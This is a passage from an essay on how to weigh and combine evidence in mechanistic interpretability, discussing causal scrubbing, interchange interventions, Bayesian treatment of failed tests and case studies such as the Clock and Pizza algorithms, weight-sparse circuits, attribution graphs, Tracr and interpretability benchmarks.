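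Probes and interventions can share a flaw too. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner describe a method that trains a probe to detect a property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until no probe of that kind can detect the property. If the model's performance drops, the researcher infers that the model was using the property. But if the probes had picked up a correlated property instead, the ablation would remove that property, and the two results would agree because the ablation was based on the probes' mistake.

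Other kinds of evidence avoid some of these problems but have weaknesses of their own:

- **Weight analysis.** A researcher can multiply a head's weight matrices to see which tokens it would copy to the output. This requires no prompts or replacement values, but it shows what the head could do and not whether the model relies on it.
- **Training dynamics.** If a mechanism produces a behaviour, the two should develop together during training. The researcher can check this in saved copies of the model, although unrelated parts may develop at the same time.
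- **Predictions on new inputs.** The hypothesis may predict unusual errors that nobody has looked for yet. This avoids the selection step, but another mechanism may make the same errors.
- **Natural variation.** A head's signal is stronger on some ordinary inputs than on others, and the hypothesis may predict more errors where it is weak. Nothing puts the model in an off-distribution state, but difficult inputs might weaken the signal and cause errors independently.

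Natural variation and patching complement each other much as the two medical studies do. Patching changes the signal while the input stays the same, so the input's difficulty can't explain the result. Natural variation can't activate a pathway that is dormant on all ordinary inputs. If both methods give the predicted result, a rival explanation has to account for the two results in different ways.

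Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the field underuses purely behavioural evidence of this kind. They recommend studying edge cases, patterns of failure and other behavioural signs of a particular algorithm. They are right that researchers shouldn't dismiss such evidence just because it comes from outside the network. A pattern of errors is little help in locating a computation, but it can rule out an algorithm that would not produce it.

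Sometimes different methods support different parts of a claim. Millière and Buckner adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, it must affect behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe bears only on the first condition. They compare probing to reading a word from the ripples after someone has thrown block letters into a pond, which doesn't show that the pond represents the word. An intervention bears on the second condition. A successful probe and a successful patch therefore each provide evidence that the other doesn't, and the claim of representation fails if either condition does.

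### Where two formal tests disagree

In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) found that causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that interchange interventions reject, and vice versa, even though both methods swap activations and compare outputs.

Causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis that every part of the network passes the whole input along unchanged. Under this hypothesis, every detail of the input matters to every part, so causal scrubbing makes no swaps between different inputs and the output can't change. Interchange interventions do swap activations between different inputs and check the hypothesis's prediction for each swap, so they can show that the hypothesis is false. They also compare results one at a time, so errors can't cancel out as they can in causal scrubbing's averages.

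The reverse happened with early versions of interchange interventions, which changed only one part at a time. Jenner and colleagues built a network with five identical components that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10. The network outputs the majority result. The false hypothesis is that two components check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both. Under this hypothesis, the network outputs "yes" if at least four components output "yes".

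Swapping one component never exposes the mistake, because the other four determine the output in both the network and the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing changes all five at once. If the original number is 7, causal scrubbing may replace it with 18 in the first two components, since both numbers are at least 5, and with 1 in the next two, since both are at most 10. Four of the five components then output "no", so the network's output is wrong. On the inputs 1, 7 and 18, causal scrubbing lowers the average share of "yes" outputs from 33 to 23 per cent.

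Later versions of interchange interventions swap several components together and also reject this hypothesis. But causal scrubbing can be stricter because it gives every path through the network its own copy of the input. Jenner and colleagues describe a small network with three paths where causal scrubbing can mix three inputs in one run, while interchange interventions can mix only two. A hypothesis that fails only on a mixture of three inputs could therefore pass the interchange test.

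They also discuss a third method, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values and checks each step separately.

| Faulty hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the whole input along unchanged | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Includes an invented mechanism that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
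| Describes only one of two identical circuits whose results the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |

The second row shows a flaw that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions share. Both measure only the final output, so their agreement is no evidence for an intermediate step that wouldn't affect that output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness (the explanation produces the same outputs as the model) and explanatory faithfulness (its steps also match the model's intermediate activations).

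A researcher could accept only hypotheses that pass all three methods, but Jenner doubts that this is always desirable. If two identical circuits give the same answer on every ordinary input, it isn't obvious that an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour has to mention both. The methods also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the hypothesis describes the same simulation with less precise numbers. Each step is nearly right, so checking the steps separately gives a small error. But the errors grow over a long simulation until the final output is completely wrong, so the other two methods reject the hypothesis. Which result matters depends on whether the researcher wants to describe the algorithm or predict its output.

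### One failure among several passes

Stegenga's main objection to robustness arguments is that methods often disagree, and looking for agreement doesn't help us decide what to believe when they do. In his example, clinical experience suggests that influenza spreads mainly through close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggest that it can travel further through the air. These results are hard to combine because the methods measure different things. An interpretability researcher has a similar problem if a probe is 90 per cent accurate, a patch restores 30 per cent of a behaviour and a steering vector works on half of the prompts.

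Counting passes is a poor solution because failures vary in importance. Suppose two independent tests with the same pass rates as before have raised a researcher's confidence from 20 to 75 per cent, and an independent third test then fails:

| P(third test passes), if the hypothesis is true | P(third test passes), if it is false | Confidence after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 53% |
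| 0.3 | 0.05 | 69% |

Each row shows two passes and one failure. In the first row, the failure outweighs both passes because a true hypothesis would almost certainly have passed that test. In the last row, the failed test is so insensitive that a failure was likely whether or not the hypothesis was true. Researchers should estimate these probabilities before running each test, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss the one that failed as a bad test.

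One failure can even leave her more confident than none. With a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that makes all three tests pass, three passes gave a confidence of 49 per cent. Two passes and a failure give 53 per cent, because the failure rules out this flaw. The difference is small and depends on the flaw making every test pass without exception, but it shows why mixed results from tests that can clearly fail may be better evidence than a perfect record.

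Stegenga points out that Bayes' rule requires probabilities that scientists often can't determine, such as the chance of a particular outbreak on an aeroplane under each theory of influenza. The problem is less severe in interpretability because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly. Researchers can therefore run a whole set of tests on many false hypotheses and count how often each combination of passes and failures occurs. These counts provide an estimate of how likely each combination is for the false hypotheses they chose, including the effects of any flaws the tests share on those hypotheses. Estimating how often a true hypothesis would produce the same combination is harder, because researchers need models whose mechanisms they already know.

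A test may also fail because one of its assumptions is false. If a patch fails but weight analysis and new inputs support the hypothesis, a backup component may be compensating. The researcher can check this by ablating both components together. Stegenga uses the term "security" for evidence that supports an assumption behind another test. Such evidence makes the other test's result more trustworthy, but doesn't count as additional evidence for the hypothesis. The clamping test provides security for DAS when it shows that a successful swap didn't depend on abnormal neuron activity.

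Some disagreements disappear when the researcher states exactly what each result is about. Williams and colleagues argue against assuming that a network has one correct division into parts, because a mechanism at one level can contain smaller mechanisms. One method may attribute a computation to a single head and another to several directions within that head's output, and both may be right. But two results can't both be right if they make opposite predictions about the same intervention.

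### Repairing a hypothesis without weakening it

When a hypothesis fails, a researcher can nearly always save it by adding an exception. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose criteria for judging whether such a change is an improvement. These criteria are part of a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

One virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit would increase

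log P(results, if E is true) − complexity of E

If the logarithm is to base 2, both terms are in bits. Suppose a researcher could have chosen any of 64 equally simple exceptions, so specifying one takes 6 bits. If the exception makes her results 8 times as probable, the fit improves by only 3 bits, so she should reject it. If it makes them 1,000 times as probable, the fit improves by about 10 bits, so she should add it. The figures depend on how she measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures can rank explanations differently.

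Another virtue, fruitfulness, is how well an explanation predicts data that weren't available when someone proposed it. Fruitfulness is the more practical check on an exception because it doesn't require measuring complexity. If the researcher says that the circuit fails only when a sentence contains three names, she can test that claim on new sentences with three names.

The virtue closest to converging evidence is co-explanation, the extent to which an explanation makes several results more probable together than they are separately:

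co-explanation = log [P(all the results, if E is true) / product of P(each result, if E is true)]

High co-explanation isn't enough on its own to support a hypothesis. In the shared-flaw example, three passes are 4.9 times as probable together as separately if the hypothesis is false, because a shared flaw would make the tests agree, and only 1.05 times if it is true. But overall, the three passes are still 3.8 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and the researcher's confidence depends on this overall ratio.

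Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that interpretability methods often neglect simplicity and co-explanation. Researchers using their definitions must still estimate how probable the results are under each explanation, so the definitions can't produce an objective ranking when those estimates are guesses. The definitions are most useful for comparing two versions of the same hypothesis, since the researcher then needs to estimate only the difference.

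### Attempts that nobody reports

These calculations assume that the reader knows about every test. Suppose a researcher tries six independent methods with the same pass rates as before, of which three pass and three fail. If she reports only the passes, a reader who starts out 20 per cent confident will become 91 per cent confident. With all six results, the reader would be only 36 per cent confident.

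She can create the same impression by reporting every method but only the best version of each. Suppose she tries four versions of each of three methods, varying the layer, the metric or the replacement value. If the versions are independent, a false hypothesis has a 59 per cent chance of passing at least one version of a given method, instead of 20 per cent. Three reported passes should then raise confidence to 54 per cent. The versions will usually be correlated, which makes the inflation smaller, but a reader can't tell how much smaller without seeing them all.

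Selection can also happen without intent to mislead. If weight analysis doesn't support the hypothesis, a researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work well on this model and leave out the result, even though she would have reported a supportive one. Several research groups may also test similar hypotheses and publish only their positive results. The agreement in the literature then looks stronger than it is, even if each paper reports all its experiments.

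Writing down the plan in advance helps here too, if it covers every method and the researcher also reports results from methods she later decided not to trust. Her reason for rejecting a method should not depend on whether its result supports her hypothesis. For example, she could reject a method because it failed to find a mechanism she already knew was there. She can still explore freely while forming the hypothesis, as long as she reserves at least one method for a final test and reports the result whatever it is.

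## Three cases in which partial results were combined

Researchers rarely calculate likelihood ratios when they combine partial results, but we can still ask what each result could have ruled out. Three projects include enough detail about their tests for us to do this. One studies a tiny network that adds numbers, another studies language models trained to have very few connections, and the third uses graphs to trace a single output of a much larger model.

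### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly learned to add pairs it had never seen, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

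Their hypothesis was that the network treats numbers as angles and adds the angles:

1. It turns each number *a* into cos(w*a*) and sin(w*a*), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies.
2. It multiplies these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum, using identities such as cos(w(*a* + *b*)) = cos(w*a*)cos(w*b*) − sin(w*a*)sin(w*b*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
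4. It adds up the results for all the frequencies to get the logit for *c*.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies clearly separates it from the right answer.

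Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the network. The vectors for the input numbers had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those.

They then tested how well the formulas fitted. In the MLP layer, they found ten directions that should carry the cosine and sine of the sum at the five frequencies, and the expected wave explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance along each one. The formula for the logits explained 95 per cent of their variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of each neuron's variance.

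They also ablated or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss on pairs the network hadn't trained on:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

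Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions made the network worse than random. Removing nearly everything else improved it slightly, which suggests that most of what the hypothesis left unexplained was noise.

A low loss isn't always good evidence for the formula. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with their fitted formula, the loss fell to 0.00000005, but any formula that solves modular addition would have given a low loss, whatever the network was doing. The 95 per cent fit is better evidence because it compares the formula with the network's own logits.

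The last kind of evidence came from copies of the network saved during training. Nanda and colleagues measured each copy's loss using only the five frequencies, and its loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the network started to depend on these frequencies for pairs it had already memorised. Its performance on new pairs didn't improve until about 9,400 passes. The mechanism therefore developed gradually, well before the sudden change in behaviour. Tests on the finished network couldn't have shown this, although these measurements relied on frequencies chosen from the finished network.

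Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results. Each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks.

Nanda and colleagues left some of the original network unexplained, including 79 neurons and 5 per cent of the variance in the logits. They also left out a path that bypasses the MLP layer. Ablating it tripled or quadrupled the loss, but the loss was still tiny and accuracy didn't change. Palumbo and colleagues criticised this analysis for not measuring how errors accumulate from step to step.

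### Another algorithm with the same circles

All these tests looked for waves at a few frequencies, so another algorithm that used the same waves might have passed many of them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such an algorithm in similar networks trained to add modulo 59. They called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre through 2. So does the point halfway between 12 and 4, and in general all pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on the same line. The network works out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The logits for the two algorithms are:

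Clock: cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(w(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the network less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Networks that use the Pizza algorithm can still be perfectly accurate because they combine several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a Pizza network and fitted the Pizza and Clock formulas to its logits. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent even though it is wrong about how the network combines the two numbers. A researcher who knew only about the Clock would probably have taken 75 per cent to mean that her hypothesis was right but incomplete.

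The wrong formula scores so well because it differs from the right one only in the extra factor. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would explain about 80 per cent of the variance. This lets us work out which of Nanda and colleagues' tests could have distinguished the two algorithms.

| Test | Result in their network | Expected result in a Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
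| Look for frequencies in the input vectors | A few stand out | A few stand out |
| Fit the Clock formula to the logits | 95% | 75–80% |
| Keep only the Clock formula's terms in the logits | Loss falls | Loss stays low |
| Remove the main frequencies | Loss rises sharply | Loss rises sharply |

The third test can't distinguish the two algorithms because it would turn a Pizza network into a Clock network. Keeping only the terms that depend on *a* + *b* replaces the extra factor with its average, about 0.64, and leaves the Clock formula multiplied by a constant. Of the four tests, only the fit to the logits distinguishes the two algorithms, so the 95 per cent was stronger evidence than it seemed in early 2023, when nobody had described the main alternative.

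Zhong and colleagues designed two more direct tests. The first checked whether a small change to either input's vector affects a logit in the same way, as it should in a Pizza network because averaging treats both inputs alike. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33. The second test found that the logit for the right answer depends strongly on *a* − *b* in the Pizza network and weakly in the Clock network.

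Zhong and colleagues accept that networks like those Nanda and colleagues studied use the Clock, but not all small transformers do. Networks usually learned the Pizza when attention had little influence and the Clock when it had more. Some may use both at once. By a strict threshold, only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Repeating the original analysis with new random starting weights couldn't have revealed this variation, because all five networks had the same design.

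*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Clock account to other mathematical operations, including combining permutations (ways of reordering a list). According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander and colleagues later refuted that generalisation by showing that networks trained on permutations under identical conditions use a different kind of circuit.

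McCracken and colleagues think the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows down the possible answers, and the right answer is the one that fits all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found neurons that follow this pattern in networks with one to four layers.

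This account is easier to satisfy than either of the original ones. By their definitions, any neuron that follows a single wave and switches on when the wave is positive will respond to a suitable set of answers, so both algorithms would almost certainly qualify. The account also doesn't describe how the network combines *a* and *b*, which is where the algorithms differ. Their mathematics also implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This matched their networks across a wide range of moduli, and it is better evidence because the prediction could have failed.

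### Circuits in models with few connections

Circuits in ordinary language models are usually too large to explain neuron by neuron. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training transformers that are easier to explain. They trained them on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models.

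The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside it was mean-ablated, meaning fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

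Gao and colleagues then interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They picked tasks that looked simple, so these results don't show how many of the 20 circuits people could understand. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons or other single channels) and nine connections. One neuron near the start of the model detects opening quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

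Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

This explanation predicts two unusual errors. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close it with only one. Both errors occurred, and the second matched the fall in the signal. Gao and colleagues found the long-list error in the complete model, so it can't be a side effect of ablation.

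The long-list error also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the error isn't peculiar to sparse models. But it also weakens the evidence for the circuit, because if long lists confuse most small models for various reasons, the error was fairly likely even if the explanation is wrong. The close match between the error and the signal is more specific evidence.

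Removing the circuits from the complete models severely damaged performance on the tasks. Gao and colleagues therefore had evidence that each circuit is sufficient when everything else is at its average, that each is necessary, and, for the bracket circuit, that the explanation predicts new errors. They are "confident" about their explanation for strings and "reasonably confident" about the one for brackets. For a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, they say only what they "believe" the algorithm to be.

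### Reasons to trust circuits that fail causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a test that makes every swap between inputs that a hypothesis permits. They divide the test into two requirements. Values with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable, and the model should still work when parts that supposedly don't matter are set to any value they take on ordinary text.

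The researchers tested the first requirement by forcing each node in a circuit to take only two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. Some of the failures may be only weak evidence against the explanations, because a node can have more than two meaningful values. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

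They found the second requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation, but gave several reasons for trusting mean ablation anyway.

Gao and colleagues argue that off-distribution activations matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that even then they should lower the score more often than raise it. That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but they chose theirs by searching for high scores. For each combination of model and task, they ran the pruning program 256 times, adjusting its settings between runs. If each run independently had a 1 per cent chance of producing a small circuit that works because of off-distribution activations, the chance of getting at least one such circuit in 256 runs would be 92 per cent. The search would favour that circuit because it is small.

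They also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's logits after pruning and were unsure whether this was justified. The adjustment could improve wrong circuits too, so a fair control would apply the whole procedure to circuits known to be wrong.

**Removing the circuit destroys performance.** Mean ablation might hide a circuit's dependence on outside information. Gao and colleagues say that removing the circuit makes this less of a concern. The removal test does rule out a complete backup elsewhere in the model. But suppose the circuit applies a rule, and a component outside it determines when the rule applies. If that component's average value happens to work on the tested prompts, the circuit will pass the ablation test. Removing the circuit will destroy performance whether or not the outside component matters, so the removal test isn't evidence on that point.

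**Patching between similar prompts can miss parts of a circuit that mean ablation finds.** In one task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name but give the variable a different type. Patching from one prompt to the other leaves the name intact, so the resulting circuit can omit all the components that copy it. Mean ablation removes the information about the name, so the circuit has to include those components. This is a good reason to prefer mean ablation to paired patching in this task, but it doesn't show that mean ablation is as good as causal scrubbing.

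Li and Janson found that activations from other prompts typically give the rest of the model more misleading information than averages do, which may explain some of the circuits' failures under causal scrubbing. A failed scrubbing test should therefore lower confidence that a circuit is complete, but by less than it would if missing mechanisms were the only possible cause.

To simplify the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues also removed a later attention layer that seemed only to amplify an earlier one. Ablating the later layer's signal raised the model's average loss on code by 0.004. Replacing it with a multiple of the earlier layer's signal, plus a constant, raised the loss by only 0.0007, so amplification accounts for about 82 per cent of what the later signal contributes. This is good evidence that the later layer mainly amplifies the earlier one, but the remaining 18 per cent could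 include other functions.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

The circuits would be more useful if ordinary models contained similar ones, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to reach the same ability. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary model.

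Changing the channel for quotation marks made the ordinary model much more likely to close a string with the other type of mark. An intervention on another task had a weaker effect. Both interventions were no larger than the difference between two real prompts, which reduces the risk of activating a dormant pathway. But the bridges were trained to make the two models work together. The results show that the translated signal can control the ordinary model, but they are weaker evidence that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

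Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary transformer with a sparse one and found that the two models' connections overlapped barely more than they would by chance, which gives some reason for caution. But they used a different task and a much less sparse model than Gao and colleagues did, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Attribution graphs can be applied to existing models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced them for large language models. A graph shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. Features are learned components that ideally each stand for one concept. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains the method in detail and extends it to models that generate images.

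The method relies on transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. To build a graph, Mazur and colleagues create a replacement model for one input:

1. They replace each MLP layer with its transcoder.
2. They add an error term equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output.
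3. They fix the attention weights and the scaling factors used in normalisation at the values they have on this input.

As long as the same features stay active, the replacement model now only adds values and multiplies them by constants. The total input to any feature is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, error terms and the original input, plus a constant. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, if a feature's total input is 10 before the constant is added, earlier features might contribute 6, error terms 3 and the original input 1.

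The replacement model always gives the same output as the real one on this input, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoders get wrong. Even a useless transcoder would produce a perfect match, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the explanation. The size of the error terms is more informative. In the invented example, they supply 30 per cent of the total, and the graph doesn't show what that part represents.

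The graph also doesn't explain why attention weights have the values they do, since it treats them as fixed. Gao and colleagues raise the same problem with the language-model version. They add that the connections between features are so noisy when measured over many prompts that researchers have to analyse each prompt separately to get a clean circuit. Researchers may therefore learn little about other prompts from a graph that is accurate for one. Gao and colleagues also warn that such circuits may partly reflect the abstractions chosen for the method, not just the model's mechanisms. They acknowledge that follow-up work has made progress on attention.

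Researchers also simplify the graphs so that people can read them. Mazur and colleagues typically start with about 10,000 nodes in a graph for an image feature. They combine the nodes for the same feature at different positions, which can hide contributions that cancel out. They then keep the features that account for 80 per cent of the influence on the target.

### Testing a graph on the original model

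Researchers can use a graph to choose which features to change, then test that choice with an intervention. Mazur and colleagues replaced the MLP layer containing a feature with its transcoder and ran the rest of the original model as usual. They multiplied the feature's activation by a chosen number to weaken, strengthen or reverse it, and examined the final image.

They report inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs in an exploratory search. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. This selection rule matters because they could probably have found a few successes among 150 graphs by luck. But we still can't infer from the graphs they kept how often a randomly chosen graph would be useful.

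In ten of the experiments, people compared images with and without the intervention and did not know which was which. They answered one question by choosing from a fixed list. Five of these experiments had three judges, whose agreement was fairly high (0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The other five had one judge each.

In one experiment, researchers tried to correct the model's habit of giving objects their usual colours. Changing the features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing only the target feature. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time as the target. The second comparison is a useful control because both sets of features come from the same transcoders, so the graph's features should have done no better if the graph contained no causal information.

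The graphs and the interventions could still share errors because both depend on the transcoder's features. If a feature mixes two concepts, the graph and the intervention can agree while both misdescribe it. Strengthening a feature beyond its natural range can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Replacing the MLP layer with its transcoder may change the image too, so the fairest comparison is an image generated using the same transcoder with the feature at its normal strength.

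The interventions are also much broader than the graphs. A graph explains one feature at one position during one step of image generation, but most of the interventions change a feature at every position and every step. The result then passes through dozens of later layers that the graph doesn't cover. A better image is good evidence that the chosen features matter, but it barely tests the individual connections in the graph.

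A researcher could test a connection more directly by removing one feature and measuring the next one in the original model. If the first feature contributes 2 of the second one's total input of 10 in the graph, removing it should lower the total to about 8. If the total falls only to 9.5, attention may have changed or another feature may have compensated. She could repeat this for many connections and compare the predicted and measured changes. Shuffling the predictions among the connections would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

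Mazur and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on two other image models. In a closely related model, the colour experiment gave similar results, and there was a similar shift during image generation from relying mainly on the prompt to relying mainly on the image so far. In a less closely related model, the effects were in the same direction. This second replication is more independent, but only a vision-language model judged the images in both, so a bias in its judgements could have affected both.

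## Checking tests on known mechanisms and explanations in use

A researcher can measure how often a test passes true and false hypotheses by running it on models whose mechanisms she already knows. Suppose she tests 50 such models, and the true mechanism passes in 45 of them while a false one passes in 10. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so a pass would raise her confidence in a hypothesis from 20 to 53 per cent. If she uses more plausible false mechanisms that include half of the right components, and 30 pass, the ratio falls to 1.5 and a pass would raise her confidence only to 27 per cent.

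These rates are informative only if the test behaves similarly on ordinary models, so it is also worth checking whether an explanation of an ordinary model is useful. The causal scrubbing researcher who doubted his own scores wanted to use this check to resolve his doubts.

### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, which has two kinds of instruction that roughly match the parts of a transformer. One kind transforms the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into an MLP. The other selects which positions to read and averages their values, and Tracr turns it into an attention head.

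Miller and colleagues, for example, used a program that gives the share of characters so far that are "x". Tracr lists the program's operations, works out which values each variable can take, and builds a block for each operation. It then orders the blocks so that each comes after those it depends on, and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. In the finished model, an MLP writes 1 wherever the character is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers over the positions so far.

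The researcher therefore knows what every component of a compiled model does, but these models are unrealistic. Most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained models seem to represent many features in overlapping directions. Compiled models also lack LayerNorm, which can partly hide the effect of an ablation. Lindner and colleagues made some of them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but these still contain components that do nothing.

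### Training a network to use a known mechanism

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to use mechanisms chosen in advance. They assigned each variable of an algorithm to a component of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they replaced a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, made the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed.

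This is not enough, because the other components can still affect the output. For example, an invented network outputs a + b − c, where a = 3x + 2 and b and c both equal x. The hypothesis is that a computes the answer and the other two don't matter. Swapping a between inputs always gives the predicted result, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. But if the input is 1 and the researcher replaces b with its value for an input of 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

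Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the components outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the output. When they left out this step, components outside the circuit affected the output. With the step included, they trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 use compiled programs and one uses a simplified IOI circuit. The models' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do.

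The researchers then ran five automated search methods on the 16 models. ACDC, which removes connections, did best, and EAP-IG did about as well. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate, all at once, the effect of patching each connection. EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean runs.

Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because these models had very small gradients, possibly a result of the researchers training them to perfect accuracy. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, since methods that fail on such small models won't work on large ones. But if small gradients caused EAP's failure, it could still work on an ordinary model with larger gradients.

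The mechanisms are also "known" only in a limited sense. Swapping activations outside the intended circuits, or replacing them with their means, had little effect, but setting them to zero did have effects. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable. This uncertainty weakens the case against zero ablation that Geng and colleagues made with one of these models. Resampling activations identified the intended circuit better than zeroing them did, which is unsurprising because training had made that circuit correct under swaps.

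### A benchmark for ordinary models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but a private test set determines the final scores.

One half of the benchmark evaluates methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and so on up to all of them. It plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness, which is 0 for an ideal method. Since nobody knows the true circuits of these models, Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to use a known IOI circuit. For that model they report the AUROC, the chance that a method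 ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Faithfulness gap, GPT-2 small | Faithfulness gap, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

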